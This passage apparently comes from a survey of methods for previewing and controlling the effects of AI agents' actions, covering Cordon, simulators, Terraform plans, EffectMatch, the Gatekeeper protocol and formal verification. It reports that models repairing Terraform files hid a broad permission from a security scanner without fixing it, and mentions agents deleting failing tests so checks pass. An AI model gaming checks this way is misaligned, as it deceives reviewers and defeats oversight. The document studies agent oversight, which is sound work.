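Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, treats the whole task as one transaction. It puts changes to local files in a private copy, which the agent's later commands read, and holds messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log.

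At the end of the task, Cordon checks the combined result against a set of rules. One forbids any path from a secret to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it, and another limits how many files a task may delete. If the result passes, Cordon moves the local changes into the real project and sends the messages. If not, it discards both. Some messages also need a person's approval, which covers only one action, one destination and a limited time.

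The two kinds of effect need different treatment because Cordon can restore a file but can't recall a message. Chen and colleagues promise complete rollback only for local changes that go through Cordon. Once Cordon has sent a message, it can only keep a record to help someone deal with the consequences.

In a test with 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection caused the harmful effect every time. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 cases in time, missed 26, and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, and built the stand-ins instead of running the actual products. The result supports the claim that some violations can be detected only by looking at several steps together, but we can't use it to estimate how many violations Cordon would miss in other workflows.

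Chen and colleagues report that Cordon made tasks about a quarter faster, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, tasks averaged 31.35 seconds when the approver accepted everything, 22.7% longer than the 25.55 seconds they took without Cordon. When the approver rejected risky actions, tasks ended sooner, averaging 23.64 seconds. On subsets of two standard benchmarks without traps, the agent did as well with Cordon as without it.

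Cordon could also give a user a preview of the whole run, which CAPER doesn't. Just before the commit, every local change is in the private copy and every message is in the outbox with its full text. The user could read them all and approve them once. She still couldn't see this preview at the start, because the agent has to do the work before there is a result to show. Rejecting local work wastes only time and computing.

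Holding messages in an outbox until the end of the task doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, as with the supplier's quote. If the agent has to ask in the Slack channel which server it may restart, the question must be sent during the task.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shell that would interrupt the user less often. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model writes a script for it. When the script reaches an outside request, NaSh would postpone it, along with any code that needs the reply, and run the rest. Once everything left is waiting, it would ask the user about all the postponed requests together. In one data analysis script, this would reduce four questions to one. But NaSh needs a complete script to find other code it can run, and a step-by-step agent has only its next command.

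Another option is to send the request and correct it later if necessary. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a task-level transaction that allows this. A failed task may end with its changes rolled back or with compensation, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. Compensation can't undo every effect, since people may remember a mistaken message even after a correction. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 had any mechanism for rolling back.

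### Simulating services that cannot be copied

A company can copy a project into a container, but it usually can't copy its bank or its customers' inboxes. To preview a request to one of these, a tool can ask a language model to predict the reply. ToolEmu did this in 2023 to find risky behaviour in agents without running their tools. WebDreamer, an early simulator for websites, predicts in words the result of each of several possible clicks before the agent chooses one. Wu and colleagues point out that ToolEmu's approach is weak because its predictions show what the model expects a tool to do, not what the tool's code does.

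Newer work trains models to predict what environments will return to agents. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. To test such models, the team recorded real environments' replies to agents, had each model predict them, and had a language model grade the predictions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including format, consistency and factual accuracy. Factual accuracy improved the most during one stage of training, by 11.3%, but remained the lowest of the five grades throughout. This weakness matters for previews because a perfectly formatted reply with the wrong amount would mislead a reviewer more than an untidy one.

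A simulator can make better predictions if it first looks up relevant data. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let it send read-only requests to the real service. To predict what a refund request will do, it might read the customer's record to find her account, then the refund policy listed there, then an exception mentioned in the policy. Each reply determines what to read next. With *D* such lookups and *K* possibilities at each, Li and colleagues prove that a simulator working this way needs at most *D* + 1 reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance may need a number proportional to K^D. For three lookups with ten possibilities each, that is at most four reads compared with roughly 1,000. The simulator can also predict an edit by running a short program on the data, instead of retyping a long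 document from memory.

In one set of tests, an agent worked through an entire task using replies predicted by a simulator, and its actions were then run in the real environment. This is close to previewing a whole run before it starts. Averaged over three models and eight groups of office, app and customer service tasks, 48.22% of these runs succeeded, compared with 13.23% when the simulator predicted each reply in a single attempt without looking anything up. Success rates ranged from 12.50% on one model's hardest office tasks to 82.17% on another's easiest app tasks. Choosing the best of 16 simulated runs raised the average to 66.97%.

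These task success rates reflect both the agent's mistakes and the simulator's. An agent can fail even when every prediction is right, or succeed when some are wrong. The simulator does cause part of the failure, because when Li and colleagues had it predict each reply several times and combine the predictions, success rates moved closer to those in the real environment.

The simulator's lookups have the same limitation as Chef's why-run. The simulated run doesn't change the real service, so every read returns the starting state s₀. If the agent deletes a record in step two of the simulation, the service will still return that record in step five, and the simulator has to keep track of the deletion. A mistake in one prediction can therefore carry over to the next. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language-model simulators falls substantially as simulated runs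 get longer.

Even a perfect prediction of a command's reply may be a poor preview, because the reply may not show what the command changes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the state without producing any informative output. A simulator that predicts an empty reply to `rm report.txt` is correct, but its prediction doesn't show the user that her report will be deleted. To provide a preview, the simulator would have to predict the changes themselves, and researchers would have to grade it on those predictions.

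A simulated preview is a forecast, so a user needs to know how often it is wrong. She could find out by saving each forecast and comparing it with what the service did, much as Terraform compares a provider's plan with its result. After a few hundred refunds, she could estimate how often forecasts omit changes that happen and how often they include changes that don't. Omissions matter more because she never approved those changes. If 2% of forecasts omit a change and the errors are independent, a run of 20 actions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of making at least one change she wasn't shown.

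## Agent actions approved by their declared outcome

Forecasting the effects of an agent's actions is hard, but a system can instead prevent the agent from making changes directly. The agent, or the person it works for, declares the desired result, and a trusted tool works out the changes, shows them and carries them out. An agent that is allowed to write Terraform files but not to call the cloud provider already works this way, and its changes get the same preview as an engineer's.

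### Agents that write configuration

Such an agent drafts a configuration, runs `terraform plan`, reads the result, corrects the file and tries again. InfoQ (2026) describes this loop and reports HashiCorp's view that engineers should not have to supervise every action in it. In HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure*, the agent proposes a change in a sandbox, a person approves the finished file, and the company's hosted service applies its policy checks to the run. The agent still chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, but those steps only rewrite a file. Terraform makes the final plan after the loop has ended, so the plan doesn't depend on what the agent might see next.

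A plan can exactly preview a declaration that doesn't match what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a private storage bucket and the agent's file declares a public one. The plan will show a public bucket, and applying it will create one.

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often this happens. He gave language models 186 written requests for infrastructure on Amazon's cloud. Each configuration had to be valid, then produce a plan, and the plan had to satisfy rules that restate the request in a form a program can check. GPT-5.4, working without documentation or a second attempt, did as follows:

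| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 28 |
| Valid, but Terraform could not produce a plan | 14 |
| Normal plan that broke the rules | 28 |
| Normal plan that satisfied the rules | 116 (62.4%) |

An engineer would have seen 144 plans, and about one in five described something other than what the rules required. Stronger models have come out since, so that share has probably changed.

Error messages help a model with the first two kinds of failure but much less with the third. Jouini let GPT-4o, an older model, look up documentation and retry up to three times. The retries raised its score from 70.4% to 84.4%, but the number of normal plans that broke the rules rose from 9 to 14, because more configurations reached the planning stage. When GPT-4o could also read the rules, that number fell to three. Most of the missing details were in the rules but not in the request, so these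 weren't simply the model's mistakes. Terraform couldn't have supplied the details either, because it has only the file to work from.

The same gap appears when researchers deploy the result. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, and let six models correct their files after failed deployments. Claude 3.5's files deployed successfully on the first attempt in 30.2% of tasks, and in 98% after it received error messages and an engineer's advice. For 51 of the 153 tasks, a cloud engineer also listed the resources and settings the user needed. On average, only 25.2% of the models' final files had all of them.

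*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) divides the job among several agents and gives them the results of plans, policy checks and trial deployments. This raised GPT-5's score from 54.90 to 74.02 on the benchmark that Jouini later updated. Without the feedback from deployment, the score dropped to 56.93.

Whether a configuration produces a plan is a poor sign of its quality. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 73.1% of GPT-5.4's valid configurations produced a plan, compared with 93.9% for CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model that produced only 132 valid configurations in 510 attempts. Across all the models, most failures to produce a plan happened because the configuration needed a value from the engineer, such as a name, and the test didn't provide one. Leaving that value for the engineer to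 supply is arguably better than inventing one, but it counts as a failure here.

A check for one specific fault can also mislead. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked three older models to repair faults that a security scanner had found in Terraform files. One fault was a permission that covered every resource instead of a named few. In nine repairs, a model rearranged the permission so that the scanner no longer detected the fault, although the permission still covered everything. The researchers could compare plans with the originals for 14 of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's repairs to real projects, and ten of those repairs removed a warning without removing the problem. A reviewer who read the planned permission closely could notice that it was still too broad, but one who saw a clean scan and a normal plan probably wouldn't look.

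The agent doesn't have to write in a declarative language, because a tool can preview the generated file whichever language produced it. With Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, for example, engineers write ordinary Python or TypeScript programs that generate CloudFormation files. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) calls the kit imperative, yet its tests inspect the generated file without deploying anything. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, solved only 34% of the 100 tasks.

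### EffectMatch and invoice 4711

With Terraform, the agent writes the declaration and a person has to notice what is wrong with it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, reverse the order. In their system, EffectMatch, the application that assigns the task fixes the acceptable outcome first, and a program compares it with what the agent's command does. Their running example is an agent that has to mark invoice 4711 as paid in a PostgreSQL database:

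1. The application approves a set of changes *A* with one member: the status of invoice 4711 goes from *pending* to *paid*. Everything else in the registered tables has to stay the same.
2. The agent proposes an SQL command. EffectMatch checks that the approval is current and unused. If somebody has blocked the vendor in the meantime, it refuses.
3. EffectMatch looks for every route by which the command could leave a lasting change. It has to be able to observe or block each one, and if it finds a route that it can't classify, it doesn't run the command.
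4. It runs the command inside a transaction and holds the transaction open. The database has a trigger, a stored rule that runs when a table changes, and this one inserts a row into a table of notifications. The command reports success.
5. EffectMatch collects a record of every write, which gives the observed changes *E*. This set contains the approved change and the new notification.
6. Because *E* differs from *A*, EffectMatch rolls back both writes. The invoice stays pending. EffectMatch also saves the rejection, so that a later task, such as reconciling the accounts, doesn't start on the assumption that the invoice is paid.

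An approver who read the SQL would have found nothing wrong, since the command doesn't mention notifications.

EffectMatch gives one of three verdicts:

- EXACT: the record of changes is complete, and *E* = *A*.
- DIVERGED: the record is complete, and *E* ≠ *A*.
- INDETERMINATE: EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete.

"Complete" means complete within a declared boundary, the scope of the preview. The system's operators also choose how finely to compare. If they compare only the number and kind of writes to each table, two imports of 200 customers look the same even if one contains a misspelled name. The third verdict is for cases such as a payment request whose reply gets lost. The payment may or may not have gone through, so EffectMatch does not resend the request or let dependent work continue.

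In the notation used earlier, *A* determines the predicted state *p*, and the registered tables are the scope *G*. EffectMatch runs the command on a provisional version of the data, as `try` does with files, instead of calculating f(s) in advance. It commits only if the result agrees with *p*, so whenever it commits, the approved outcome was an exact preview within the boundary. Terraform's contract also compares the result with the plan, but only after the service has made the change.

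### What the tests of EffectMatch measured

Zhang and colleagues took 12 tasks from a public benchmark of shopping, customer support and travel bookings. Before running anything, they worked out each task's approved outcome from the request and the starting data. They then introduced four kinds of fault and ran each combination of task and fault three times. The comparison system rejected a run only if one of its tools reported an error.

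| Fault | Tasks in which it changed the result | Wrong results committed by the comparison system | Wrong results committed by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing write | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| A repeated write | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| An altered value | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| A change to an extra field | 12 | 36 | 0 |

These are the 39 task-fault combinations that the paper reports. In the other nine tasks, repeating a write did not change the final data, and EffectMatch correctly committed those runs. It also committed all 36 runs without a fault.

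A larger test covered 206 tasks, using the saved result of an earlier clean run as the approved outcome for each. It therefore shows that EffectMatch can enforce an outcome it is given, but not that people can write such outcomes for 206 tasks. EffectMatch committed all 618 clean runs and none of the wrong results. With no check, 354 runs with a missing write and 138 with a repeated write ended in a wrong commit. The system that watched for tool errors also blocked 21 clean runs, because the recorded calls had hit an error and then recovered from it.

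The researchers then removed one check at a time. Without comparing results, EffectMatch committed all 117 faulty runs in the 12 tasks and all 27 in a separate set of three database tasks. The other removals were narrower, with 20 runs each. When the record left out the extra write, every run passed. When EffectMatch stopped checking where an approval came from, it accepted a substitute approval every time. EffectMatch also normally ties its permission to the version it has checked. Without that link, it checked an invoice marked *paid* but committed a version marked *cancelled* that had replaced it, in all 20 runs.

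In another test, Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of runs that looked identical beforehand, one clean and one with a hidden harmful effect. An approver who admits *x* of the clean runs in advance can therefore stop at most 38 − *x* of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol admitted 8 clean runs and stopped 30 harmful ones, the most that limit allows. A program that observed the changes afterward could tell the clean run from the harmful one in all 38 pairs.

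All the wrong results came from faults the researchers had inserted. They also ran three live agents on six tasks, and the agents produced the correct data in all 108 runs, though three runs didn't save it until the researchers fixed how a run ended. We therefore know that EffectMatch catches differences, but not how often real agents would cause them. It adds only about a millisecond to a typical task in the local tests.

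### Who writes the approved outcome

One of the 12 tasks is a request to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order for a phone and a phone case. The phone has arrived, but the case hasn't shipped. The approved outcome cancels the case, refunds 35 to the original payment methods, marks the order as partially cancelled and leaves the phone unchanged. If the agent refunds 36, EffectMatch rejects the result.

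To get from "cancel" to those four values, Zhang and colleagues wrote a specification by hand and a separate program to calculate the refund. That is close to implementing the company's cancellation rules a second time. It may be worthwhile for a company that handles thousands of cancellations, but nobody will have written such a program for a request that occurs once.

The agent can't fill the gap by deriving *A* from its own command, because the comparison would then only confirm that the command did what the agent meant it to do. A separate language model would be more independent, but it may leave things out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a system in which a model writing safety rules for agents produced only 70.96% of the necessary ones. They also point out that a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't contain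 enough information to settle the difficult cases, however good the model is.

The approver also needs to know the database well. Suppose the company wants the notification about invoice 4711 and has had that trigger for years. An approver who forgets the trigger will write an *A* that no correct run can satisfy, and EffectMatch will reject every attempt to pay the invoice. This mistake is much safer than approving a change she didn't expect. But to get the invoice paid, she has to predict what the command and the database will do together, so she still needs the effect function that declaring the outcome seemed to make unnecessary.

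EffectMatch also requires an unusually controlled database. Administrators must register its tables, triggers and functions in advance (the public tests used 11 to 13 tables) and block its connections to other databases and the network. Permissions and functions must stay the same during the run, and EffectMatch keeps all registered tables locked until it commits or rolls back.

Many services an agent uses don't offer a transaction that a tool can hold open. EffectMatch can restrict the request before it goes out and read the result afterwards, but if the result doesn't match the request, it can only stop the work that depends on them. In a test with GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track problems, it detected all 40 changed titles but did not undo the changes.

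### Small sets of known operations

A system can also limit the agent to a few operations whose effects a tool can already predict, instead of asking for a complete outcome. *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (Abebayew, 2025) proposes this as the Gatekeeper protocol. The agent receives a structured document that lists the parts of a project, such as its files. It can request to view, edit, write or delete a file. To delete one, it writes `{"delete": {}}` in the request field of that file's entry. A trusted program checks the request, carries it out and returns an updated document. If the request is invalid, the project stays as it was.

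Abebayew calls these requests declarative and contrasts them with a shell command such as `rm -rf`, but "delete this file" is also a command in the ordinary sense. These requests differ from shell commands because the trusted program has a closed resource model, with a short list of operations and an explicit target for each. The program could therefore preview every request exactly, whether or not we call the requests declarative. However, its model covers only the text of the files. One of Abebayew's three test tasks is to write a script that collects data from a live website, and the document can show the script but not what happens when somebody runs it.

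The agent completed an average of 73% of the work across those tasks and seven language models, compared with 55% for a ReAct agent with the same abilities. It acted on a false belief about the project 0.8 times per run, while the ReAct agent did so 3.4 times. These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small and Abebayew didn't measure previews or harm.

Even a simple file edit has to specify where it applies. An agent might read a file and decide to replace lines 40 to 52. If a colleague then adds a line at the top, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and still reports success. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. He first defined the correct result of each edit, then expressed the edit in several formats and shifted or reindented the surrounding code.

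| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Nearest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The figure for line numbers applies to a shift of one line. Even in unchanged files, edits that identified their target by function name went to the wrong function 12.7% of the time, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

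A quotation works better because it includes part of the state the agent expected to find. If the text has changed, the edit fails and the agent can read the file again. EffectMatch's approval offers similar protection when it specifies *pending* as well as *paid*. The protection also depends on the program refusing ambiguous matches. When the quoted text occurred more than once and the program took the first occurrence, about 2% of the exact edits went wrong unnoticed. Looser matching is riskier for edits with several parts, where the nearest match was wrong 39.3% of the time.

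Althoubi's own method accepts a near match only if it is both very close and clearly better than the next one. It made one unnoticed error in 8,320 trials, but applied only about half of the simple edits after the file had changed. He created the changes artificially, so the results don't show how often agents run into this problem. His method also checks only that an edit goes where the agent intended, so it would still apply an edit that contains a bug.

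### What an agent can declare

These systems handle files and database rows, where a tool can hold the new version back. Agents do many other things, and each allows a different kind of declaration:

| Action | What somebody can declare beforehand | What nobody can declare |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | The old text and the new text | What people or programs will do with the new text |
| Update a database row | The row, its old values and its new ones | The consequences outside the database |
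| Create a cloud resource | The fields that the configuration sets | The address the provider will assign, and whether it has capacity |
| Send a message | The recipient, the text and any attachments | Whether the recipient reads it, and the reply |
| Make a purchase | The item, the seller, the highest price and the delivery address | Whether the seller delivers the right item on time |
| Debug a program | The tests that should pass, and the files the agent may change | The cause of the fault, and so the repair |
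| Negotiate | The opening offer and the limits on an agreement | The other side's offers, and so the final terms |

An exact preview of a message can still leave out the result the user cares about. She can read every word of an apology to a customer before the agent sends it, but no tool can show her whether the customer will stay. `kubectl diff` also doesn't show what controllers will do after a change is applied, but engineers know the rules that controllers follow and have no such published rules for how a customer will respond.

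Debugging and negotiation differ from the other rows because the user declares a condition instead of a set of values. Many possible programs satisfy "all tests pass," including one from which the agent has deleted the failing test. She can add that the test files must not change, but only if she thinks of it. In general, the more results a condition allows, the less it shows her about the one she will get.

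In both cases, she can still preview the last step exactly. The agent can show her the changed lines after it finds a repair, or the contract after it reaches an agreement and before anyone signs. For debugging on a copy, this preview covers nearly everything that matters. It covers less of a negotiation, because the messages sent before an agreement have their own effects. If the agent offers £450 and the seller refuses, there is no contract to approve, but the seller now knows that she would pay £450.

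### The dispute over a larger model

These tools' models leave out the entries in the right-hand column, so one response is to build larger models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a framework of this kind with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

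Checking an action against a specification requires less than an exact preview. The verifier only has to show that every state the model allows is acceptable, or that unacceptable states are sufficiently unlikely. Suppose an agent may negotiate for a used van, and the specification is that it must not spend more than £5,000. The model can allow for anything the seller might say. If the payment program blocks any spending above the limit, the proof is easy and doesn't require predicting the conversation. CaMeLoT's check of every path through a plan was a small example of the same approach.

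Later that year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a proof is about the model, not the physical world. He argued that for the most serious threats, nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to make the proof mean much. Wang and colleagues, writing about agent permissions rather than this framework, raise a related difficulty for specifications. A user can't list in advance everything an agent may need to do, because new sub-goals come up as it works and outside conditions change. Whether even "delete all .tmp files" is safe depends on how she uses those files.

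Wang and colleagues support their view with a survey of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen prompt users to approve actions, 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accept written rules. None relies on an automatic check of each action against the user's original request. The survey is good evidence of what companies find practical today, but it doesn't show that better models are impossible.

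The critics have a stronger argument from experience with Terraform. Its plans miss most violations of the rules that Qiu and colleagues found for Azure, even though a cloud service is an artificial system with documented fields and thousands of engineers use its Terraform provider every day. If a model of one company's servers has such gaps, a model of everything an agent might affect will have many more.

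Supporters can reply that the model needs to cover only what the agent can affect. EffectMatch does this by blocking commands that have an unclassified outlet, and a company could do it by letting an agent control only a warehouse's heating. Such limits make a guarantee realistic but rule out open-ended work. That is acceptable for heating, but not for a general assistant.

A model that lets the other side say anything, as in the van example, works only for some specifications. It works for a spending limit, which doesn't depend on what the seller thinks. But if the specification is that the agent must not mislead the seller, the model has to represent what he will believe after reading each message. The verifier can't prove that he won't be misled if the model allows every possible belief, so somebody has to justify excluding some of them.
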